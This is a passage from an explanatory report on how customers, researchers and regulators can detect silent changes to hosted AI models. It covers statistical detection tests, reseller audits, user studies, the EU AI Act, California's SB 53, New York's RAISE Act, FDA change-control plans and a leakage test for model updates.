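The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour, so each test has to pool the answers from several hours. The confidence intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the table doesn't prove that tracking is better overall. Its advantage is clearer for small changes: tracking reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the deletion had to reach about one in 16 for the algebra questions and half for model equality testing. Tracking could also detect a single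 step of further training. All three methods had trouble detecting training with LoRA, a light form of training that changes the weights much less.

### What the monitoring found

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model on one provider's service. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and reported a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A difference of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers chose such high thresholds because they could not check whether a reported change was real.

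They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Fireworks had nine across 14 monitored endpoints, Chutes had 11 across 71, and OpenAI had none across 19. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open models, so this doesn't show that open models change more often than others. But customers can't rely on published weights to keep a hosted service stable, since the host also chooses the precision, template and serving software.

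In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a particular change, so the false alarm rate on real services is unknown.

Most services don't return the log probabilities these tests need. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. GPT-6 Astra does not support them either. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and keep its answer constant, or refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 began to require at least 16 tokens of output through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own interface.

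An hourly test is also likely to miss faults that affect few requests. Anthropic's August 2025 routing error initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A tester who sent one request an hour would have reached the wrong server about once every five days, and a single odd response would barely change a daily average.

### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for interfaces that return only words. It relies on "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the response.

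Border inputs are useful because of how temperature works. A model gives each candidate word a score, and if only two words matter, the probability of the first is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ temperature))

where the gap is the first word's score minus the second's. Suppose the words are tied and an update raises the gap from 0 to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the first word's probability rises from 50 to about 51 percent, which a tester would struggle to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises from 50 to 99.3 percent, and a handful of answers is enough to reveal it. If the gap was already 2, the same update has no visible effect at the low temperature, because the model chooses the first word practically every time before and after. As the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt therefore becomes more and more sensitive to small changes, and every other prompt becomes useless.

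A server set to a temperature of zero can give different answers to the same prompt because it rounds close scores to the same value, and batching can then change which answer it picks. Without rounding, exact ties should almost never occur, and the server should always give the same answer. These rounding errors create noise for other tests but make this one possible. To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each for later comparison.

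In the simplest version of the test, the tester raises an alarm if either period contains a word that the other lacks. Suppose the model splits evenly between two words and the tester collects three new answers. An unchanged model will give the same word all three times in 25 percent of tests, so three answers to one prompt produce far too many false alarms. With ten new answers, the rate falls to 0.2 percent. Using five prompts with three answers each also helps, because an unchanged model would give unanimous answers on all five only about once in 1,000 tests. If an update makes the model always choose one of the two words, the tester will almost certainly detect it. An update that leaves the words tied will go unnoticed however many answers the tester collects.

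Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts with three answers each, and averaged how far the answers to each prompt had shifted. On altered open models, this gave a detection score of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. The best competing method that uses only text, a version of model equality testing at zero temperature, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The $2.20 pays for a complete test of 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 for log probability tracking pays for one request an hour, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

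They found border inputs on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints, though on some of these the model had to reason before it answered, which costs more. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matches an entry in the public change log of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. This confirms that the method can catch a real replacement, but Together AI had announced that one. Two more changes may be related to another entry in the same log, and the other five have no known cause.

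### Testing a reseller

Many customers buy access to a model through a reseller, which could save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Comparing the reseller's answers over time won't detect this if it has used the cheaper model from the start. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the reseller's answers with those from a trusted source, usually the developer's own interface.

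Miao and colleagues' test uses five simple prompts that ask the model to choose from a fixed set, such as numbers, letters or colours. Language models choose unevenly even when told to pick at random, and the answers they pick most often vary from model to model. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the trusted source and 50 from the reseller, then checks for each prompt whether the proportions differ by more than chance. The test combines the five results so that strong evidence from one prompt counts even if the other four show no difference. An audit takes 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. Collecting the trusted answers costs up to $0.96, but the tester can reuse them.

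Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 models, with one substituted for the other. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time. That average covers 15 substitutes for each honest reseller, so it could exceed 99.5 percent even if the test wrongly flagged honest resellers 5 percent of the time.

Honest resellers are more likely to fail an audit if they add their own instructions. The researchers kept the model the same and changed its settings. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 percent of audits. When they added an instruction about the form of the answer, such as a request for lowercase, DeepSeek's Flash model passed at most 1 percent. A failed audit is therefore good evidence that the reseller's system differs from the official one, but weak evidence of fraud. A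 dishonest reseller could also recognise the five audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

### From "changed" to "worse"

All of these tests detect differences, so an improvement or a trivial change can trigger them as easily as a decline in quality. On one Chutes endpoint, for example, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens.

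To show that a system got worse, a tester needs answers from before and after the change that someone can grade, on tasks that matter to users. That takes many more cases. If two versions disagree on 12 percent of questions, as in the dog example, a tester needs about 2,300 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point drop in accuracy. The tester also has to measure how much results vary when the system hasn't changed, and avoid mistaking a change in behavior or formatting for a loss of ability, which was a problem in the 2023 study of ChatGPT.

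An outsider usually can't collect answers from the old system after a complaint arises, because the provider may have replaced it. Customers who depend on a model therefore need to save scored answers while it is working well. They can then run a cheap detector every hour and repeat the expensive test only after an alarm. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using log probability tracking in this way.

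### Whether users notice

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people can detect a change in a system by using it, without any statistics. Each of 252 participants recruited online completed eight searches for matches to a portrait from the American Civil War. For each search, the software randomly chose one of two Microsoft face recognition models, from 2017 and 2021. After every search except the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous one.

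On these photographs, the newer model returned an average of 20 candidates and the older one 378, and the newer one also found more of the correct matches. The screen displayed the number of candidates for both searches side by side. Even so, only 48.87 percent of the 1,764 judgements were right, about what guessing would achieve. Participants reported a change in 56.98 percent of the cases where the model had changed and 61.62 percent of the cases where it had not, so their reports were no evidence of a change.

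Participants mostly based their judgements on how accurate the results seemed. Neither the number of candidates nor the waiting time, which the researchers deliberately varied, had a significant effect. On average, participants rated the newer model as more accurate. They could tell good results from bad ones, but not whether a bad result came from a different model or a harder photograph, because the photograph usually changed between searches too. Someone who repeats the same task every day would have a better basis for comparison.

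In their second study, Mohanty and colleagues asked 10 active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying Civil War portraits, to keep diaries for two weeks. The site had added a newer face recognition model in April 2023 and let users switch between it and the old one. The study examined how users perceived the two models and why they preferred one. The users developed conflicting theories of how the models differed, so even experienced users who know that a model has changed may describe the change unreliably. Because these users knew which model they had selected, the study couldn't test whether they would notice a silent update.

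### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

Within days of GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, users complained that it had become less intelligent. On 12 September OpenAI's head of product for Codex, known as Tibo, announced that the company had found and fixed several faults, according to 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report. Skills (reusable instructions) that users had written for earlier models were activating too often or preventing Astra from checking its work. An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make the model stop early or reply to old messages, and by OpenAI's rough estimate affected 4,000 to 5,000 users. Misconfigured servers had also measurably lowered quality for a small share of requests. OpenAI switched off the experiment and removed the servers.

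These faults confirm part of the complaints, but 财闻 gives no figure for the loss of quality. The faults also don't establish a general decline, since two affected only some users or requests and the skills mattered only to people who had them.

Complaints continued. On 15 September OpenAI released a new version of its ChatGPT and Codex software, which some users said had helped a little, according to 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Users also claimed that OpenAI was sending requests to cheaper models and that people writing in Chinese were worst affected. The article cites forum posts for these claims and has no test results from before and after the supposed decline.

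An article in 快科技 recommends a web page meant to identify the model behind a user's account. The user gives Astra three random challenges and pastes the answers into the page, which checks them for each model's typical choice of "random" numbers. The method works on the same principle as the reseller test, but the article gives no error rate. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, one answer to each of their five prompts identified the right model only 63 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for five answers to each. Settings also affect the answers, so a result that doesn't look like Astra could come from Astra with a different system prompt.

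### When complaints are good evidence

Complaints have often pointed to real faults. Willison (2026) concluded that complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, which Anthropic confirmed, were "grounded in real problems", while Tibo and the Codex team found only small faults in 2025. In both cases the company had to confirm the faults from its own records, because the complaints alone couldn't identify the cause.

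Specific complaints are more useful than general ones. Thai characters in an English answer are a fault whatever the user expected, but a model can seem less clever because the user's tasks got harder or because an exciting launch led to disappointment. 快科技 notes that complaints of this general kind follow almost every major release. If so, they are weak evidence about any particular model. Changing expectations are a less likely explanation when complaints rise suddenly long after launch, or when they differ between people who use the same model through different products.

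The claim that OpenAI gave Chinese-speaking users a cheaper model remains unsupported, though nobody has disproved it. A fair test would compare affected and unaffected accounts in the same version of the app, with the same settings and prompts. Comparing the app with the API would not be enough, because differences in their instructions could produce different answers even from the same model. Clearly different answers from the affected accounts would be evidence of unequal treatment, but testers would still have to score the answers to show that those users also got worse service.

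## What the law requires when a model changes

When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes to their models, none confirmed or denied any specific change. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York can require developers to document changes. But the public will see only part of these records, and the EU's strictest rules have not yet taken effect.

### What applies in December 2026

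The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, and others because they are safety components of regulated products, such as some medical devices. The dog app is in neither group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

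One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They did not publish their first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, until October 2026.

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

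A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's rules for it take effect has to comply only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor could go on selling its 2027 hiring tool under the old rules, and its change records would be the main evidence that the design had not changed significantly. The exemption also gives the vendor a reason to leave faults unfixed, because a large enough repair would bring the tool under the Act.

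### Records for high-risk systems

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to write technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market and to keep the documentation up to date. Annex IV lists what it must include, such as the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, dated and signed test reports, accuracy for specific groups of people, and "relevant changes" over the system's life. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

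This resembles the dog-app company's registry entry, but the provider decides which changes are relevant. Annex IV also doesn't require results from the old and new versions on the same cases. A regulator with two editions of the file could see that accuracy for older applicants had fallen, but not how many answers the update had changed from right to wrong.

The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers*. However, Article 11 does not expressly require the provider to keep earlier versions of the documentation. If a provider overwrites the file with each update, the regulator may find only the latest accuracy figures.

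Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they run. The logs must help identify situations that could create a risk or amount to a substantial modification. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years, so a job applicant who complains eight months after a rejection may find that the documentation still exists but the log of that day's ranking does not. Even if the log still exists, it may not show which version ranked the applicant, because Article 12 doesn't expressly require most systems to log a version identifier.

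After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance under a monitoring plan. The Omnibus dropped a compulsory template for this plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

### When a change is substantial

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose that the assessment covered. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if the system stays with its current user. Changes that the provider specified in advance can be exempt.

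A new assessment may be less demanding than it sounds. For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The EU's general guide to product rules, the Blue Guide, also allows a manufacturer to reuse tests of anything the modification did not affect.

The main difficulty is the meaning of "affect". It could cover only updates that make the system stop meeting a requirement, or any update that changes the degree to which it meets one. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Almost any retraining might affect accuracy, so this wording could cover most updates.

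CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, describes several changes to a hiring tool that may or may not count as substantial modifications. In one case, routine retraining on the past year's applications slightly shifts performance between demographic groups. In another, the employer lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page, which changes the risks but not the code or weights. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, and CERRE recommends that they list changes that do and do not qualify.

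The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. An A/B test of a modified hiring tool on real users could therefore count as deployment of the new version. The Act has a separate procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but it requires a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved, which an ordinary A/B test rarely has.

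If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system, it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that the Act does not appear to require the company making the change to tell the original provider about it.

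### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date for the Commission's AI Office and give companies that build on the model the information they need. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties published in July 2025, is clearer than Article 11 about old records. Companies that sign it agree to update the documentation when the model changes and to keep previous versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

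The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model that its own provider trains further as the same model, so an update like DeepSeek's July 2026 retraining of V4 Flash would require updated documentation but would not legally create a new model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its documentation duties then cover only the modification.

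If the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁶. Very few customers could afford to reach it. The rule is fairly easy to apply, but it measures the size of a modification, not its effect. A company could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to reach the threshold.

### California, New York and federal guidance

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. According to ZwillGen, the report includes the release date, supported languages, types of output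 and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

The law is aimed at disasters, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It doesn't require developers to compare a new version with the previous one, so a developer could comply without mentioning that its model had become worse at translation.

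SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". An earlier Californian law on training data, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), also applies to substantial modifications. It defines them as updates that materially change a system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning. A court might borrow this definition, but the earlier law only requires developers to describe their training data, so its threshold could be too low for a report on catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators removed the attorney general's power to revise some of SB 53's other definitions. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

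SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risk. If they materially change it, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law does not require a similar justification for changing a model.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. Because the New York law follows California's approach, the same question is likely to arise about which updates are large enough to matter.

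Federal guidance covers a wider range of systems but is voluntary for private developers. The 2023 risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends including change management in plans for monitoring deployed systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists change logs among documentation practices in its 2021 AI accountability framework.

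### Three changes to a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells a tool in the EU and California that ranks job applicants, and the EU's high-risk rules already apply to the tool. The tool runs on another developer's general-purpose model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company first adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to prefer applicants without career gaps. It later fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old applications, using 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Finally, the model's developer trains a replacement from scratch with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the company switches the tool to it.

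| Change | EU high-risk rules | EU general-purpose rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance, for instance by disadvantaging parents | No new duty, because nobody trained the model | No report |
| Small fine-tune | Unclear, and more likely substantial if accuracy shifts between groups | A millionth of the original computing power, so the company does not become the model's provider | No report |
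| Retrained model | Probably substantial, unless the first assessment allowed for a new model | The developer must document the new model | The developer must publish a report |

The new prompt involves no training, but it could harm applicants more than the other two changes. A rule based on computing power cannot detect this risk, but the high-risk rules can if the company tests how the prompt affects parents.

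The Californian column would be less certain if the model's developer had made the first two changes itself, because SB 53 doesn't settle whether either would create a modified version of the model. A prompt probably wouldn't, since it leaves the weights unchanged. A small fine-tune might, especially if it made the model more willing to help with weapons.

### A narrow or a broad reading

On a narrow reading, an EU provider would need a new assessment only when an update created a new risk or increased an existing one beyond what the first assessment covered. On a broad reading, the provider would need one whenever an update might change how well the system met a requirement.

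CERRE favours a fairly narrow reading of what counts as a substantial change, because developers update AI systems constantly and fear of a new assessment could discourage them from making improvements. Anthropic, for example, withdrew a harmful Claude Code instruction after four days. If a coding tool were high-risk and every prompt change counted as substantial, Anthropic might have needed one assessment to add the instruction and another to remove it. Users would have been left with the worse version during the second assessment. CERRE's series had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, though CERRE describes its research as independent. Its argument is strong for urgent repairs but weaker for planned releases, since the provider of a hiring tool, for example, can often do the assessment itself and reuse earlier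 tests.

A narrow reading risks letting small losses add up, as they can with DISCERN. If a vendor retrains its tool every month and each update makes it half a point less accurate for older applicants, the tool could lose six points of accuracy for them in a year. The vendor is also the first to decide whether its own update is substantial. It can make an update less likely to qualify by defining the initial assessment broadly, so that more of its later changes count as foreseen.

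Changes can also add up across several systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarm threshold on the ward. The risk system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's vendor tested it with the old scores, so its warnings may get worse even though that system hasn't changed. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

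CERRE suggests a compromise in which regulators would allow routine updates but periodically check whether a series of them had added up to a substantial change. This seems better than either extreme, as long as the provider compares the current system with the version it last assessed and not just with last month's. For that comparison, the provider needs the old version, or at least that version's answers to a fixed set of test cases, but Annex IV does not clearly require it to keep either.

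### Records for regulators and for the public

| Record | Minimum retention | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Authorities and the bodies that assess systems |
| EU high-risk logs | Usually 6 months | The provider or user that holds them, and authorities on request |
| EU general-purpose model documentation | 10 years for signatories of the Code, including old editions | The AI Office on request, with some information for companies building on the model |
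| SB 53 transparency report | None stated | The public |
| SB 53 incident reports | None stated | State authorities |

The EU also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and it will list most high-risk systems in a public database. Neither the summary nor the database has to include a history of updates.

In California, developers may redact trade secrets and security information from the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027, the public will get anonymised annual summaries, which might not identify the model or version involved.

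One advantage of confidentiality is that a company may tell a regulator about a security flaw it couldn't safely publish. But a regulator has to know something is wrong before it asks for a file. Users are the most likely to notice that a new version is worse, and they can't check their suspicions against the records.

Under the EU's Omnibus, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request a system's documentation through the authority that supervises it. A rejected applicant who suspects that an update made a hiring tool worse for older people could complain to such a body, which could then ask for the test results by age group.

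## Changes declared in advance and tests of whether an update stayed within them

A developer can avoid some of the legal uncertainty about updates by describing its planned changes in advance. In the United States, makers of medical devices that use AI can do this with a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, set out the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their impact.

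### One device and its plan

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that doctors find hard to tell apart from similar diseases. Its result is either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". The FDA's review of the original version, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, reports a test on 137 patients with suitable scans. Fibresolve detected 55 percent of those who had IPF (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 82 percent of the others (its specificity). The FDA objected to how Imvaria had set its targets, but it saw a small probable benefit and authorised the device in 2024. It also required a further study, because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and the results might not hold for modern ones.

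In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that lets Imvaria alter its model's architecture, add training data, or add information other than the scan, such as the patient's age. For each change, the protocol requires Imvaria to compare the new version with the previous one, using the statistical standards of the original clearance. The new version must at least be non-inferior, meaning that any loss of performance stays within a set margin. For all three changes, the main risk listed in the impact assessment is that the device might perform worse or work for fewer kinds of patient. Imvaria guards against this by running the new model on a test dataset and checking the software. It must apply to the FDA again if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to the device's intended use.

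Imvaria has since used the plan to build a second version. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Imvaria, compared it with the first in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Version 2 adds another model, which also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the device uses version 1 instead.

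The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, including 83 with the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points, and version 2 passed because the confidence intervals ruled out losses of more than about 1 point.

The two versions gave the same result for 96.7 percent of patients and different results for the other 10. The published rates imply that version 2 was correct for eight of these 10 and version 1 for two, so the update caused two negative flips. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, but this test seems to compare how often each version gave a positive result, which was 63 times for both. Testing which version was correct more often gives p = 0.11, so the improvement could still be due to chance.

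A margin of 10 points is generous for a device that detects 41 percent of cases. With enough patients, a version that had lost 9 points of sensitivity could pass while missing more than a fifth of the cases that version 1 finds. Repeated losses are limited because each new version must also meet the original device's targets of more than 30 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. The study also reused the old scans from the original test, so it doesn't settle the FDA's doubts about modern ones.

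### How users learn of a new version

The law behind these plans lets the FDA require labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also covers labelling and quality-system obligations. Imvaria must record and approve every design change in an internal file, whether or not it needs FDA review. But the FDA's public summary of the Fibresolve plan doesn't explain how doctors will learn that a new version has replaced the old one.

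*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 (5.4 percent) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives the study's figures on what the plans disclosed: 90 percent listed the planned modifications, 83 percent described the protocol, 74 percent had a plan for notifying users and 72 percent included an impact assessment.

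Of the devices with a notification plan, 70 percent used changes to the label or instructions, 33 percent used a message in the software, 30 percent used direct correspondence and 18 percent used release notes. More than half used at least two of these. A doctor who has used a device for a year may have no reason to reread its instructions and could easily miss a change announced only on the label.

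Dabek and colleagues consider the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. Timing may be part of the reason, since the FDA did not issue the first final version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, until December 2024. Many makers may also have had no updates to plan. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on regulating medical AI, notes that makers generally lock these models once they are authorised.

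### The European exemption

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar purpose for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance are not a substantial modification, and need no new assessment, if the provider set them out in advance at the time of the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The FDA reviews each American plan, but in the EU the provider of a hiring tool can usually assess its own system, so it would approve its own list of future changes. Article 43(4) also better suits systems that adjust themselves in use than systems like Fibresolve, whose maker trains and releases each version. The provider of a system like Fibresolve might instead rely on the Act's general definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. The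 duties for high-risk systems have not started yet, so nobody has tested either route.

Usama and Qadir point out that the American and European rules both assume there is evidence that an update changed a system only where the developer declared it would. They knew of no method for producing such evidence for language models. Fibresolve has one task, so comparing its overall accuracy before and after an update covers most of what could go wrong. A language model retrained on medical questions also answers questions about law, history and arithmetic, so its developer has to check those answers too.

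### Declaring where an update will act

Usama and Qadir propose that the developer commit to a region of inputs, called a declared change envelope, before training the update. The developer can define the envelope with a rule, with a description that a fixed model applies to each input, or with a score and a cut-off. The developer then publishes a hash of the definition so that anyone can later check that it hasn't changed. Without this commitment, the developer could wait for the results and then define the envelope to include every input whose answer had changed.

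After training, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same real requests. Every decision that differs outside the envelope counts as leakage:

leakage = changed decisions outside the envelope ÷ all decisions outside the envelope

The comparison uses only the two versions' decisions, so it can be made without knowing the right answers. Suppose the dog-app company wants to retrain breeds-14 to tell huskies from malamutes. It could declare an envelope consisting of the photographs that breeds-14 identifies as either breed. If the new version also changed its answers on black-and-white photographs of poodles, those changes would be leakage.

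A limit on the total number of changed decisions would be simpler, but it cannot do this job, because a useful update is supposed to change some decisions. The total has two parts:

total change = (share of requests in the envelope × share of those that change) + (share outside × leakage)

In one of the experiments, a company wants its model to file news about science and technology under business. News classification made up 8.9 percent of the requests, and the update changed 23.7 percent of those decisions. Even if it had changed nothing else, the total would have been:

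0.089 × 0.237 + 0.911 × 0 = 0.021, or 2.1 percent

A limit of 2 percent would therefore reject an update that did exactly what the company wanted. A limit of 5 percent would allow that update, but also one that left every news decision unchanged and changed 5.5 percent of the others (0.05 ÷ 0.911). Limiting leakage separately avoids both problems.

### Watching the results as they arrive

Like DISCERN, this method lets the developer stop testing as soon as the evidence is good enough. Stopping early is risky with an ordinary test. Usama and Qadir simulated an update whose leakage was exactly at a 2 percent limit and rechecked an ordinary test after every five decisions. The test wrongly certified the update in 33 percent of trials, although a single check should do so at most 5 percent of the time. Their own test wrongly certified it in 0.05 percent of trials.

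The test works like a series of fair bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that leakage is 5 percent. If the claim is true, the gambler breaks even on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. If the gambler reaches $20, the developer can reject the claim with 95 percent confidence. The 1 in 20 limit also holds if leakage is above 5 percent.

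The gambler doesn't know the true leakage, so the $1 starts out spread evenly over every rate from 0 to 100 percent. If the first t decisions are all unchanged, the gambler has:

1 ÷ ((t + 1) × 0.95^t)

This is $19.89 after 157 unchanged decisions in a row and $20.81 after 158, so the developer can certify leakage below 5 percent after the 158th. A developer who fixed the sample size in advance and looked only once would need 59 unchanged decisions. Much of the difference comes from spreading the bets over so many possible rates.

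Each changed decision makes the test longer, so a developer who finds one needs 210 decisions in all. A stricter limit also requires more decisions. Certifying leakage below 2 percent takes 451 unchanged decisions, or 172 with a version of the test built for one limit chosen beforehand. If an update's true leakage is 1 percent, the first test typically needs about 2,340 decisions to certify it below 2 percent. These figures assume that the requests are a random sample of real traffic and that the developer did not use them to train or choose the update.

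### What ordinary updates changed

Most of the experiments used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from 11 subject areas. The letter the model preferred was taken as its decision. The table gives the results, as percentages, for three updates that Usama and Qadir made to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using LoRA, the light form of training.

| Update | Questions in the declared scope | Decisions changed in scope | Leakage | Share of all changes that fell in scope |
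|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 18.4 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 33.5 |
| Legal questions | 11.1 | 24.2 | 9.5 | 24.0 |
| News filing rule | 8.9 | 23.7 | 21.8 | 9.7 |

Across these updates and the same ones on Llama 3.1 8B, only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions fell inside the declared scope. Running the unchanged models in different batches altered less than 1 percent of decisions, so noise explains very few of the changes outside that scope.

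A test of average accuracy would have missed the medical update's leakage. Outside medicine, the update changed 9.9 percent of decisions, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points because about 4.4 percent of decisions went from wrong to right and 3.3 percent from right to wrong. The other 2.2 percent went from one wrong answer to another. Ten fine-tuned models published by other developers similarly changed 6 to 14 percent of decisions, while their average accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One of them, an adaptation of Llama to Russian, changed 14.1 percent of the decisions on English questions.

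The news update did more obvious damage. After it, the model filed 83 percent more of the science and technology articles under business, as intended, but its accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.5 points. In the training data, science and technology was always option D and business option C, so the model had partly learned to choose option C whatever the question. When the researchers shuffled the options, leakage fell from 21.8 to 7.9 percent and the loss of accuracy disappeared.

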